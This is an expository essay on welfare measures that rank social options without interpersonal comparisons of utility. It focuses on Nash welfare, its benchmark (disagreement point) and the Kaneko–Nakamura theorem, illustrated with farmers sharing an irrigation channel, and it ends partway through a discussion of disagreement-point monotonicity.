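# Choosing a benchmark allocation for measuring welfare without interpersonal comparisons

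## Why a welfare measure may need a benchmark

A welfare measure ranks social options, such as budgets, laws or divisions of a scarce resource, by how well people fare under each. The best-known measures compare people with one another. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so a planner must judge whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Maximin ranks options by how well the worst-off person fares, so the planner must know who that is. A smaller family of measures compares each person's welfare only with that person's own welfare under a benchmark, a single allocation or state used for everyone. The benchmark may be the status quo, the worst possible state or an equal division. Nash welfare, the product of everyone's gains over the benchmark, is the most studied of these measures.

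These measures come from social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many individual evaluations into one collective ranking, and from bargaining theory, where the benchmark is called the disagreement point. Part of their appeal comes from economists' old unease about comparing one person's welfare with another's. In 1932 Lionel Robbins urged economists to keep value judgements separate from science, and many readers took this as a reason to stop making such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Robbins explained half a century later that he had meant to clarify the normative status of these comparisons, which he considered useful and necessary.

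### Two farmers and one channel

Suppose Mira and Tomas farm along the same irrigation channel. The cooperative that runs it can adopt plan A, whose timing suits Mira's vegetables, or plan B, whose timing suits Tomas's orchard. It can also close the channel and leave both farms dry. Mira prefers plan A, Tomas prefers plan B, and both prefer either plan to no water. There may be no way to tell whose gain is larger. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) treats irrigation as a typical case of this kind. Crops need different amounts of water, and the amounts shift with season and rainfall. A planner can know that each farmer benefits from more water without knowing how their benefits compare.

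The cooperative can at least learn how strongly each farmer feels about plan B relative to plan A and to no water. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard method in 1944. The cooperative offers Mira a choice between plan B for certain and a lottery that yields plan A with some probability and no water otherwise. It raises the probability of A until she finds the two equally good, say at 50 per cent. If her preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous in the probabilities, and if mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses her choice between them, then the expected value of some utility function ranks all lotteries as she does. If no water is assigned 0 and plan A is assigned 10, plan B must get 5. Tomas, let us say, finds plan A for certain as good as a 30 per cent chance of plan B and no water otherwise.

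| | No water | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Tomas | 0 | 3 | 10 |

Nothing in the farmers' choices fixes the 0 or the 10. Replace a utility function u by a·u + b, with a positive, and every expected utility changes in the same way, so the ranking of lotteries stays as it was. The number b moves the zero and the number a changes the unit, much as happens between Celsius and Fahrenheit. What the choices do fix is the probability at which Mira was indifferent:

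(u(B) − u(no water)) / (u(A) − u(no water)) = 0.5

The subtraction removes b and the division removes a, so this ratio is the same on every scale that fits her choices.

The usual measures fail because their rankings depend on a and b, which can be chosen freely for each person. Adding the numbers in the table ranks plan B above plan A, 15 to 13. Doubling Mira's unit doesn't change her preferences, but it puts plan A ahead, 23 to 20. Maximin has the same problem. The lowest number is 3 under A and 5 under B, so maximin favours B. Adding 100 to all of Tomas's numbers raises the lowest number under A to 10 and leaves it at 5 under B, so maximin then favours A.

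R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 book on game theory, attributed the difficulty of comparing two people's utilities to the lack of any "outside thing" that both could measure. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) show that such a thing would have to be a way of changing social states, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, that raises every person's utility by the same amount. Money would serve if each person's utility were money plus some function of other goods, since one more unit of money would then raise anyone's utility by one unit. But several common units may fit the same preferences. Caradonna and Raines show that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a sum of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Nash welfare each add up comparable utilities, but in different units. A planner therefore still needs an economic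 or ethical reason for choosing a unit. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their comparable numbers match what people feel.

### What the planner may compare

Social choice theorists distinguish two main kinds of interpersonal comparison, which relate one person's welfare to another's. A level comparison concerns how well off people are, as in "Mira is worse off under B than Tomas is under A." A gain comparison concerns how much people gain or lose between two options, as in "Mira gains twice as much from a switch from B to A as Tomas loses." In *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) count a statement as meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every change of scale that preserves the information in the utilities. If the zeros and units of Mira's and Tomas's utilities can be chosen separately, neither statement above is meaningful.

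Once a planner accepts a few axioms, the choice of admissible scales also narrows the rules the planner can use. Weak Pareto requires society to prefer x to y whenever everyone does. Continuity rules out jumps in the ranking after tiny changes in utility. Independence, which Kenneth Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities at those two options.

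Independence guards against a form of manipulation. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, give an example with two people whose costs are (2, 4) under option x, (4, 2) under y and (3, 3) under z. Dividing each person's costs by the difference between that person's highest and lowest cost, then adding the results, gives x and y the same total. If only the costs under z change, to (1, 8), x wins with the lower total, though nobody's evaluation of x or y has changed. Anyone who can influence how people evaluate z can therefore steer the choice between x and y.

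Shilov and colleagues group the classical results into four information classes. They use costs, but the table restates the classes in terms of utilities, where uᵢ is person i's utility.

| Information class | Rescalings that change nothing | Meaningful comparisons between people | Rule under weak Pareto and independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal level comparability | any increasing transformation, the same for all | levels | maximin: the lowest uᵢ |
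| Cardinal unit comparability | a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with one unit a for all | gains | weighted sum of the uᵢ |
| Cardinal full comparability | a·uᵢ + b, with one unit and one zero for all | levels and gains | mean of the uᵢ plus a term for inequality |
| Cardinal non-comparability | aᵢ·uᵢ + bᵢ, separate for each person | neither levels nor gains | none, apart from dictatorship |

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that level comparisons with anonymity (the identity of the people makes no difference) permit a rule that looks only at the worst-off person, the best-off person, or any other fixed rank. A further axiom in favour of the worse off selects the lowest rank, which gives maximin. In the weighted sum, anonymity makes all the weights equal. A simple rule that uses full comparability is the mean minus γ times the distance from the mean down to the lowest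 utility, with γ between 0 and 1. This is utilitarianism at γ = 0 and maximin at γ = 1.

Deciding which comparability class applies is partly a matter of judgement. Shilov and colleagues illustrate this with 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters who share the last stretch of road. If travel delays are fully comparable, on the grounds that everyone has 24 hours in a day, the planner can favour the long-distance drivers on the shared stretch to make up for their earlier delay. If only gains are comparable, it makes no difference which drivers get the fast lane. And if the long-distance drivers accepted the commute in return for a larger house, one can argue that the two groups' delays are not comparable at all.

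### Why separate scales leave only a dictator

Cardinal non-comparability is the cautious assumption. Under it, Mira's numbers convey more than a ranking, because they show that her preference for B over no water is half as strong as her preference for A over no water. But Amartya Sen proved in 1970, as theorem 8\*2 of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, that this extra information is useless as long as independence holds.

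The reason is a piece of school algebra, which Blackorby and Bossert set out. Take any two utilities s and t with s different from t, and any other two numbers s′ and t′ in the same order. Put

a = (t′ − s′) / (t − s) and b = s′ − a·s.

Then a is positive, and a·u + b turns s into s′ and t into t′. If s and t are equal, shifting the zero is enough. So Mira's 10 for plan A and 5 for plan B become 1,000 and 999 with a = 0.2 and b = 998, and Tomas's 3 and 10 become 0 and 700 with a = 100 and b = −300. The new numbers make it look as if Mira hardly cares which plan the cooperative adopts and Tomas cares a great deal, but under cardinal non-comparability they carry the same information as the old ones.

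Suppose two sets of utilities agree on who prefers A to B and who prefers B to A, but may differ otherwise. By the algebra, a planner can rescale each person's utilities in the first set to match those in the second at both A and B. This rescaling cannot change the social ranking, because the choice of each person's scale carries no information. The two sets now have the same utilities at A and B, and independence makes utilities elsewhere irrelevant, so both sets must give the same social ranking of A and B. The social ranking of any two options therefore depends only on who prefers which, and the lottery data do not affect it.

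That puts the planner back in the setting of Arrow's 1951 theorem. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive social ranking while satisfying weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship.

An example with two people shows how a dictator emerges. Suppose society ranks plan A above plan B when Mira prefers A to B and Tomas prefers B to A. Now add a third plan, C, and let Mira rank A above B above C while Tomas ranks B above C above A. Society still ranks A above B, and it ranks B above C because both people do, so by transitivity it must rank A above C. Since only their preferences between A and C can affect how society ranks that pair, society must side with Mira whenever she prefers A to C and Tomas prefers C to A. Similar steps extend this result to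 all pairs, making Mira a dictator. Treating A and B as tied does not avoid the problem, because if A ties with B and B ranks above C, then A still ranks above C, as Mira prefers and Tomas does not.

Shilov and colleagues say that no rule is admissible. Hall and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, state more exactly that weak Pareto, independence and continuity together allow only rules that follow one named person's utility, and that anonymity excludes those too.

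### A third fixed point

Theorists disagree about which assumption to give up. Blackorby and Bossert conclude that the most promising response is to allow interpersonal comparisons. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond, in a 2004 survey that Baccelli discusses, suggest it may be better to abandon independence and treat comparability as welcome but not essential. Benchmark measures follow this approach but weaken independence only a little.

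A rescaling has two free numbers, a and b, so it can turn two utilities into any two numbers in the same order, but that choice then fixes the value of any third utility. When Mira's 10 and 5 become 1,000 and 999, her 0 for no water has to become 998. Her gains over no water are now 2 from plan A and 1 from plan B, so A still gives her twice the gain that B does. For Tomas, no water goes from 0 to −300, his gains are 300 from A and 1,000 from B, and their ratio is still 0.3. So if the planner can consider no water as well as A and B, the ratio of a person's two gains is the same on every scale.

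The partial independence axiom fixes one option x₀, the benchmark, and allows the social ranking of any two options to depend only on people's utilities at those options and at x₀. Most of the protection against manipulation remains, because a change in how people evaluate some other option z still cannot affect the choice between x and y, though a change in how they evaluate x₀ can.

The two ratios, 2 for Mira and 0.3 for Tomas, have no units, so a planner can combine them. Nash welfare multiplies them. The product is 0.6, which is less than 1, so Nash welfare ranks plan B above plan A. This calculation doesn't compare their gains. Mira's gain from plan A is 10 on one scale and 2 on another, and there is still no fact about whether it exceeds Tomas's.

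Baccelli objects to the usual description of such rules as free of interpersonal comparisons. If ratios of gains have the same value on every admissible scale, then the statement that Mira's ratio is higher than Tomas's is meaningful, and it relates one person's welfare to another's. On this account, independence had prevented the planner from using comparable information that was already available, and relaxing it is one more way of allowing interpersonal comparisons. The objection seems right, and it means that benchmark measures avoid interpersonal comparisons of levels and gains, but not all interpersonal comparisons.

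A planner can also keep independence in full if each person's utility has a natural zero, so that only the unit is arbitrary. Ratios of utilities are then meaningful without naming a benchmark option, and Shilov and colleagues give the resulting rule as the product of utilities, each raised to a positive weight. The natural zero serves as the benchmark, because a utility measured from it is already a gain. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no such zero, so the planner has to supply one by naming an option. In the irrigation example, no water was an easy choice, but partial independence requires only that some option be fixed, so the cooperative could have named last year's timetable instead.

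## How Nash welfare turns a benchmark into a ranking

Nash welfare takes a benchmark x₀ and each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility uᵢ, and gives every option x a score:

W(x) = (u₁(x) − u₁(x₀)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(x₀)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(x₀))

The option with the higher score ranks higher. John Nash used this product in 1950 to pick one settlement of a bargaining problem, with x₀ as the outcome if the parties fail to agree. As a welfare measure, it ranks all the options instead of only picking the best one. For the two farmers, with no water as the benchmark, plan A scores 10 × 3 = 30 and plan B scores 5 × 10 = 50, so plan B ranks higher.

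Rescaling anyone's utility does not change this ranking. The subtraction cancels any shift of a person's zero, and a new unit multiplies every option's score by the same factor. On the odd-looking scales used earlier, the scores are 600 and 1,000, twenty times their old values.

This helps a planner who knows the shape of people's utilities but not their scale. Hall and colleagues consider solar producers whose combined output exceeds what the local grid can carry, so the operator must cut some of them back. Producer i loses θᵢ for each unit of power cut, and the operator cannot check θᵢ. With a complete shutdown as the benchmark, a producer who feeds in xᵢ units gains θᵢxᵢ. The score is the product of the θs times the product of the xs, and since the θs are the same under every option, the operator can rank options by the product of the xs alone. To minimise the producers' total loss, the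 operator would need to know each θ.

Nash welfare also ranks lotteries. The planner calculates each person's expected gain, then multiplies the gains together. If the cooperative adopts plan A with probability p and plan B otherwise, Mira's expected gain is 5 + 5p and Tomas's is 10 − 7p. The product is largest at p = 3/14, about 21 per cent, where the gains are 6.07 and 8.5 and the score is 51.6. That lottery ranks above both plans. Under the axioms of expected utility, no lottery can rank above every outcome it might lead to, so Nash welfare violates those axioms for the cooperative even though it assumes that each farmer satisfies them.

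The score is useful only when everyone gains. If Tomas's gain is zero, the product is zero whatever Mira gets, so an option that gives her 10 ties with one that gives her 1. Losses are a bigger problem because two of them multiply to a positive number. Losses of 5 and 10 score 50, the same as plan B.

### Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem

Many formulas give rankings that don't change when each person's utility is rescaled separately, so this invariance alone is a weak reason to choose the product. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave a better reason by proving that the product is the only ranking that meets four conditions. They start from people's preferences over lotteries rather than utility numbers, so two sets of numbers that represent the same preferences count as the same data. This builds cardinal non-comparability into the set-up.

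The theorem requires at least three alternatives besides the benchmark, which Kaneko and Nakamura call the origin and assume nobody prefers to any other alternative. It covers only lotteries that everyone strictly prefers to the benchmark, so every gain is positive.

Pareto and continuity are the same conditions as before, now applied to lotteries. Anonymity requires that the social ranking stay the same if people swap preferences, for example if Mira has Tomas's preferences and Tomas has hers.

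The remaining condition combines a weakened form of independence with neutrality, the requirement that the names of the options make no difference. It applies to two pairs of lotteries, p and q, and p′ and q′, which may come from societies with different preferences. If each person ranks all mixtures of p, q and the benchmark in the same order as the corresponding mixtures of p′, q′ and the benchmark, society must rank p′ against q′ as it ranks p against q.

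Mira's choices among mixtures reveal the ratio of her two gains because the mixtures can include the benchmark, no water. If they could include only plans A and B, she would always choose the mixture with more of A, and the planner would learn only that she prefers A.

Shilov and colleagues derive the same formula from partial independence. Utilities at two options and the benchmark, with arbitrary zero and unit, carry the same information as preferences over mixtures of the three, so both axioms give the planner the same information. Partial independence doesn't mention neutrality, and anonymity is optional in their version. Without anonymity, each gain in the product has its own exponent.

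### Why the conditions leave only a product

The proof first turns a ranking of options into a ranking of lists of numbers. It sets everyone's utility at the benchmark to 0, so plan A becomes the list (10, 3) and plan B the list (5, 10). Suppose two options in another society also have the lists (10, 3) and (5, 10). People there rank the corresponding mixtures the same way, so their society must rank the two options as the first society ranks A and B. The social ranking thus depends only on the lists of gains, and any two lists of positive numbers have a definite order.

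That order is also transitive because, for any three lists, there is a possible society in which three alternatives have exactly those gains, and society's ranking of these alternatives is transitive. This step requires three alternatives besides the benchmark.

Next, we assign each list a single number by comparing it with lists whose two entries are equal. By Pareto, (5, 10) ranks below (20, 20) and above (1, 1). Lotteries between an option worth (20, 20) and one worth (1, 1) produce every equal list in between. By continuity, society is indifferent between (5, 10) and one of these lists, and by Pareto there is only one such list. Call its common entry V(5, 10), and define V in the same way for every other list a. The equal lists serve only as a scale. An entry of 7 for both farmers doesn't mean that they gain equally, because the planner could have chosen other units for either of them.

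Now use the freedom to rescale. Changing Mira's unit by a factor k₁ and Tomas's by k₂ leaves their preferences as they were, so it can't change the social ranking of any two lists. Start from society's indifference between a and the equal list with entry V(a). Multiply Mira's entries by k₁ and Tomas's by k₂ on both sides:

(k₁a₁, k₂a₂) is as good as (V(a)·k₁, V(a)·k₂).

The list on the right is the list k = (k₁, k₂) with both entries multiplied by V(a). Since k is as good as the equal list with entry V(k), multiplying both by V(a) makes the list on the right as good as the equal list with entry V(a)·V(k). Therefore

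V(k₁a₁, k₂a₂) = V(k) · V(a).

So V turns multiplication of lists into multiplication of numbers. In particular, V(a₁, a₂) = V(a₁, 1) · V(1, a₂), which separates Mira's part from Tomas's. Each part is a function f of one positive number with f(st) = f(s)·f(t), and by Pareto and continuity it never decreases. The only such functions are powers. For any number of people, then,

V(a) = a₁^c₁ × a₂^c₂ × … × aₙ^cₙ, with no exponent below zero.

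Kaneko and Nakamura took this part of the argument from a lemma by Osborne. It shows that a continuous, increasing ranking of lists of positive numbers can be represented by a product of powers of the entries if the ranking doesn't change when each entry is rescaled separately. The exponents here add up to 1 because a list whose entries are all 7 must be assigned the number 7.

The last step of the proof uses anonymity. Suppose Mira's exponent were 2/3 and Tomas's 1/3, so that the list (2, 1) ranked above (1, 2). If the farmers traded preferences, the first option would have the list (1, 2) and the second (2, 1), and the ranking would flip. That would violate anonymity, so the exponents must be equal. V is therefore the geometric mean of the gains, which ranks options exactly as the plain product does.

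Anonymity also rules out dictators. Hall and colleagues allow some exponents to be zero as long as one is positive, which is all that weak Pareto requires. If Mira's exponent is 1 and Tomas's is 0, the product is just Mira's gain, and she is a dictator. Adding a benchmark makes rankings without a dictator possible, but excluding dictators requires anonymity or a stronger Pareto condition, under which a gain for one person at nobody's expense always improves the ranking. Shilov and colleagues list only positive exponents, although they start from weak Pareto.

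### What offsets what

The product amounts to a rule about proportions. Doubling one person's gain exactly offsets halving another's. It makes no difference whether the doubling takes someone from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000, as it must if units are arbitrary. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the planner can equally well add up the logarithms of the gains. In that form, a small rise in person i's utility adds the amount of the rise divided by i's current gain. Each person's utility thus has an implicit weight of

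1 / (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(x₀)).

If a change of unit doubles all of Mira's numbers, her gain doubles and her implicit weight halves. The planner never has to set these weights.

At plan B, where the gains are 5 and 10, Mira's implicit weight is 0.2 and Tomas's is 0.1. Increasing the chance of plan A raises her utility at a rate of 5 and lowers his at a rate of 7, so the weighted total changes at a rate of 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.3. Because this rate is positive, the best lottery includes some chance of A. As that chance rises, Mira's weight falls and Tomas's rises, until her weighted gain equals his weighted loss at a chance of 3/14.

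The weights at the Nash optimum are 1/6.07 for Mira's gains and 1/8.5 for Tomas's. On the scales these weights produce, each of them gains exactly 1 at the Nash optimum, and their total is 2 under plan A, plan B and every lottery between the two. The Nash optimum therefore ties for the highest total and has the highest minimum, so utilitarianism and maximin both accept it on these scales. A different set of plans would call for different scales, though, so the planner can find the scales only after finding the Nash optimum.

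Nash welfare also appears in work that assumes utilities are comparable across people. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook treatment, Moulin makes this assumption and takes utilities to be positive. He requires that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it, that rescaling everyone's utility by the same factor leave the ranking unchanged, and that a transfer of utility that narrows a gap never make things worse. Together with continuity, these conditions leave a family of measures: the sum of u^p for 0 < p ≤ 1, the sum of log u, and minus the sum of 1/u^q for q > 0. Ordinary utilitarianism is the case p = 1. As q grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin, which compares outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, then the second worst-off, and so on. The sum of logarithms, which gives the Nash ranking, is the limiting case between the other two types as p and q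 approach 0. Moulin describes Nash welfare as a sensible compromise between utilitarian and egalitarian measures.

The sum of logarithms is the only member of the family whose ranking never changes when we rescale one person's utilities separately. Doubling Mira's utilities adds log 2 to the sum under every option, so the order stays the same. In a sum of square roots, the same doubling multiplies Mira's term by about 1.41 and leaves Tomas's unchanged, which can change the order.

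For this reason Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, object to calling Nash welfare a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. Such a trade-off presupposes that the planner can measure both on a common scale. They instead describe the product as encoding the two jointly, with each person's improvement over the benchmark measured against their own prospects. Moulin's description is reasonable when utilities are comparable between people, but otherwise total utility and the gaps between people's utilities are undefined, so the product cannot balance them.

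### Whether the trade-off is a comparison in disguise

A planner who moves from plan B towards plan A makes Mira better off and Tomas worse off. The planner may therefore seem to rely on a comparison of their gains hidden in the formula.

Both farmers have the number 0 at the benchmark, which can look like a claim that they are equally badly off without water. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) answers this with an analogy. One can pick a special temperature, such as the boiling point of water, and a special mass, such as that of the standard kilogram, and then sort objects into those above and those below each. Doing so doesn't compare one object's temperature with another's mass. In the same way, one can say that both farmers are above their benchmarks without comparing their welfare.

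The implicit weights look more suspicious. At plan B, one unit of Mira's utility counts as much as two of Tomas's. At plan A, where the gains are 10 and 3, it counts as much as 0.3 of his. But a hidden rate of exchange between the two units would not change from one plan to another while both scales stay fixed. One could object that the rate changes because welfare matters more to those who have less of it, which is how the logarithm works in Moulin's setting. That objection depends on knowing who has less, and the ranking doesn't include that information. Multiplying Mira's utility by 100 reverses the judgment that she gains less than Tomas under plan B, but leaves the ranking of every lottery unchanged.

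There is still a comparison in the formula, though of another kind. With two people, plan B beats plan A exactly when

Tomas's gain from B / Tomas's gain from A > Mira's gain from A / Mira's gain from B.

The left side is 10/3 and the right side is 2, so B ranks higher. Baccelli finds that such rules compare ratios in this way, and the comparison doesn't involve levels or gains.

A more radical objection is that the planner's verdict creates the comparison. Karni and Weymark (2024) describe Ken Binmore's view that a social observer's choices reveal interpersonal comparisons of utility, much as a shopper's choices reveal preferences. John Broome goes further, in an argument that Nebel quotes in an online discussion. Broome argues that to say one benefit counts for more than another is to say that bringing it about is better, and that such ethical judgements "help to determine our metric of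 good". On his account, people's good gets its numerical meaning from the requirement that it add up to the general good.

If we apply Broome's view to Nash welfare, the logarithm of a person's gain is the true measure of that person's good. Doubling Mira's gain and doubling Tomas's would then benefit them equally, by definition. Caradonna and Raines come close to this when they treat Nash welfare as a sum of comparable utilities in a unit of its own. But many people think that a smaller benefit to someone badly off can count for more than a larger benefit to someone well off. That position doesn't seem contradictory, but it would be if "counts for more" meant "is larger", as it does on Broome's view.

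Nebel (2022) defends a different answer in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, which is about a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, society's do too, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society ranks options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi thought that this held even without interpersonal comparisons. The usual reply, which Hall and colleagues give, is that comparisons enter through the weights. Nebel sides with Harsanyi and argues that the weights are dimensional constants, not pure numbers.

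On Nebel's proposal, Mira's weight in the sum has units, of overall goodness per unit of her welfare, like a dimensional constant in physics. Near the Earth's surface, an object's weight in newtons is about 9.8 times its mass in kilograms, or 0.0098 times its mass in grams. The constant changes because it is in newtons per unit of mass. Similarly, doubling all of Mira's numbers halves her weight in the sum, so the ranking stays the same. By contrast, the ranking by the unweighted sum of the farmers' utilities flipped from plan B to plan A after such a change. The weights convert each person's welfare into overall goodness without relating Mira's welfare to Tomas's. In the same way, a shop can add the cost of flour to the cost of milk using a price per kilogram and a price per litre, without deciding whether a kilogram is more than a litre.

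Nebel's reply also works as a defense of Nash welfare. The implicit weight 1/gain is measured in the inverse of Mira's unit of utility, so it adjusts automatically when that unit changes. The weight's role in the trade-off is therefore not evidence that Nash welfare compares Mira's welfare with Tomas's.

But the same reply weakens the case for choosing the product over other rules. If weights can carry units, a weighted sum also avoids comparing people's levels or gains, and it satisfies independence in full without a benchmark. Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem excludes it by requiring that rescaling one person's gains leave the ranking unchanged. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel argues that conditions of this type don't follow from the absence of comparisons. They treat a change in the unit of measurement the same as a real change in how much is at stake for someone. Suppose every plan became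 twice as good for Mira, relative to no water, as it used to be. Her preferences over lotteries would be the same, and so would the Nash ranking. A weighted sum with a fixed weight per unit of Mira's real welfare would now give her more influence. To prefer that result, a planner needs to compare Mira's welfare only with what it was before, not with anyone else's.

That criticism refutes any claim that non-comparability alone forces a planner to use the product. It matters less in practice, because a planner whose only evidence is people's choices among lotteries can't detect the doubling or find the right weight for Mira, but can use the product without doing either.

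### Equal exponents and the two patients

Another advantage of the product over a sum whose weights carry units is that it can satisfy anonymity, the requirement to treat people equally, without comparing their gains. A planner could give Mira and Tomas equal weights in the sum, but a weight of 1 per unit of Mira's welfare and a weight of 1 per unit of Tomas's are equal only in number, like 1 kilogram and 1 litre, and changing one farmer's unit would make the numbers differ. The exponents in Nash welfare are pure numbers, so if Mira's and Tomas's are equal, they stay equal on every admissible scale.

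Anonymity is still a moral demand. It requires equal exponents, so a 10 per cent rise in Mira's gain counts exactly as much as a 10 per cent rise in Tomas's, however much or little either of them has at stake. Neither the benchmark nor the arithmetic supports this requirement. An allocation scheme might have reasons for unequal exponents, such as priority for emergency crews, but keeping them equal is also a moral choice.

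Kaneko and Nakamura tested the demand on a hard case. Two patients have the same disease, and there is one dose of medicine. The dose would certainly cure the first patient. It would cure the second with a probability of only 1/100. Let the benchmark be that neither recovers, and give each patient's own recovery the utility 1. If the first patient gets the dose with probability p, the expected gains are p and (1 − p)/100, and the score is

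p(1 − p) / 100.

This score is largest at p = 1/2, so Nash welfare recommends tossing a coin, although that lowers the expected number of recoveries from 1 to 0.505. Replacing the 1/100 chance with one in a million would not change the recommendation, because the chance multiplies the score of every lottery, just as the unknown losses did for the solar producers.

Most people would give the dose to the first patient, but two replies are consistent with the theorem. The first is that this verdict compares the patients' gains. It assumes that recovery is worth about as much to one patient as to the other, so a sure recovery is worth about a hundred times a 1/100 chance of one. Someone who refuses all such comparisons can consider only each patient's own point of view. For the second patient, getting the dose is the best option, and the planner can vary only the probability of getting it. On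 that basis, it is hard to object to giving each patient an even chance of the dose.

This reply is consistent, but it limits where the theorem applies. In the medical case the comparison seems easy, because both patients face the same disease and the same recovery. We would not believe a doctor who claimed to have no idea whether recovery matters a hundred times more to one than to the other. A planner who can make that comparison has information that cardinal non-comparability excludes, and has good reason to use it and drop the product. The coin toss is defensible only to the extent that the planner really cannot compare the patients' gains.

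The second reply is that we should rank policies rather than one-off choices between named patients. Suppose a hospital sets its policy before anyone knows which of the two patients will respond to the medicine, and each is equally likely to. Each patient's chance of recovery is 1/2 if the hospital always treats the one who would respond, and about 1/4 if it tosses a coin to decide whom to treat. Both patients prefer the first policy, so Nash welfare ranks it higher without anyone having to compare their gains.

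Elokda and colleagues build their proposal for sharing out priority lanes on a highway on a similar point. They note that in many one-off problems Nash welfare ignores fixed differences between people and hands out the resource at random, and they suspect that this is part of the reason the measure has had little attention. When the problem repeats, Nash welfare can also take account of how each person's needs vary over time. Say one driver values the lane at 9 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and another values it at 100 on Monday and 900 on Tuesday, each on a private scale, and only one of them can use it each day. A coin toss on each day gives expected gains of 5 and 500, for a score of 5 × 500 = 2,500. Giving each driver the lane on the day that matters more to that driver scores 9 × 900 = 8,100, which is the best possible. A planner who added the numbers would instead give the second driver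 both days, for a total of 1,000 against 909. Nash welfare doesn't compare the sizes of the two drivers' numbers, so the second driver would gain nothing by multiplying every reported number by ten.

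## How moving the benchmark changes the outcome

Suppose two people face two options, A = (10, 4) and B = (6, 6), with the first person's utility written first. With the benchmark at (0, 0), Nash welfare ranks A above B, because 10 × 4 = 40 and 6 × 6 = 36. If the benchmark moves to (0, 3), the gains become 10 and 1 under A, and 6 and 3 under B, so B now ranks above A by 18 to 10, even though neither person's utility from either option has changed.

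A better benchmark shrinks people's gains, whereas shifting the zero of someone's scale leaves them unchanged. The second person's gain from A falls by three quarters and their gain from B by only half. Nash welfare depends on proportional changes in gains, so the better benchmark counts against A more than B.

For any benchmark (c, d) that is worse than both options for both people, A wins when

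(10 − c)(4 − d) > (6 − c)(6 − d).

When the products are multiplied out, the terms in c × d cancel, and A wins if d < 1 + c/2. With c at 0, B wins once d passes 1. With c at 4, B wins only once d passes 3, so from (4, 2.5) A wins again, by 9 to 7. Which option wins depends on where the two people's benchmarks lie relative to each other.

### Dividing a sum of money

The size of the effect is easiest to see when n people divide a sum of money C and each person's utility rises in a straight line with money. Units make no difference to the ranking, so the planner can work in dollars. Write dᵢ for person i's benchmark and xᵢ for the amount person i receives. The gains xᵢ − dᵢ always add up to the surplus, which is C minus the sum of the benchmarks. Among positive numbers with a fixed sum, equal numbers have the largest product, because replacing two unequal gains g and h by their average raises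 their product by (g − h)²/4. So everyone gains the same number of dollars:

xᵢ = dᵢ + (C − (d₁ + … + dₙ)) / n

With C = 100 and the benchmark (0, 0), two people get 50 each. Moving the benchmark to (40, 0) reduces the surplus to 60, so each person gains 30 over their benchmark and the split becomes 70 to 30. Elokda and colleagues describe this as an equal split of the surplus after compensating people for the fallback they give up. Raising one person's benchmark by a dollar increases that person's share by (n − 1)/n of a dollar and reduces each other person's share by 1/n of a dollar. With two people, one gains 50 cents and the other loses 50 cents, though bargainers in the laboratory tend to respond less than this.

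With two people the formula reduces to x₁ = (C + d₁ − d₂)/2, so the benchmark affects the split only through the difference d₁ − d₂. The benchmark (0, −40) therefore also gives 70 to 30. In a negotiation, this gives each side as much reason to damage the other's fallback as to improve its own. When the formula is used to measure welfare, the person who would be much worse off at the benchmark ends up with less.

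Some moves don't change the best outcome. From (20, 20) the split is still 50 to 50, and from (55, 15), halfway between (40, 0) and the split it produces, it is still 70 to 30. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) states as an axiom that if the benchmark moves straight towards the chosen outcome, the choice should stay the same. Nash welfare satisfies this axiom whenever the possible outcomes form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. Such a move shrinks everyone's gain at the chosen outcome by the same proportion, so all the implicit weights rise by the same factor and their ratios don't change.

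A solution can also take account of a fallback without subtracting it. *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) studies bargaining in which some members of a group can act together without the rest. Its solution subtracts each person's own disagreement payoff, but treats what a subgroup could achieve only as a constraint on the outcome. Suppose three people divide 100, and the first two could leave with 60 between them and share it however they liked. An equal split already gives the pair 66.7, so the threat changes nothing. If they could leave with 80, the constraint binds and the division becomes 40, 40 and 20. A planner who instead built the 80 into the benchmark as (40, 40, 0) would reach 46.7, 46.7 and 6.7. The pair gets more under this benchmark because it receives a share of the remaining 20 on top of the 80.

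### Who gains when one person's benchmark rises

In all these examples, a person whose benchmark rises does better. Under Nash welfare in general, raising a person's benchmark never leaves them worse off. Suppose person i prefers option x to option y. As i's benchmark rises, i's gains over it from x and y fall by the same amount, so the smaller gain, from y, falls by a larger proportion. The ratio of i's gain from x to i's gain from y therefore rises, while everyone else's ratio stays the same. If x beat y before, it still does, so the best option cannot switch to one that i likes less.

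Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, asked the same question of the best-known bargaining rules, keeping the set of possible outcomes fixed and raising one person's benchmark. The rules include Nash's, the egalitarian rule, which gives everyone equal gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could have had. The standard setting assumes that

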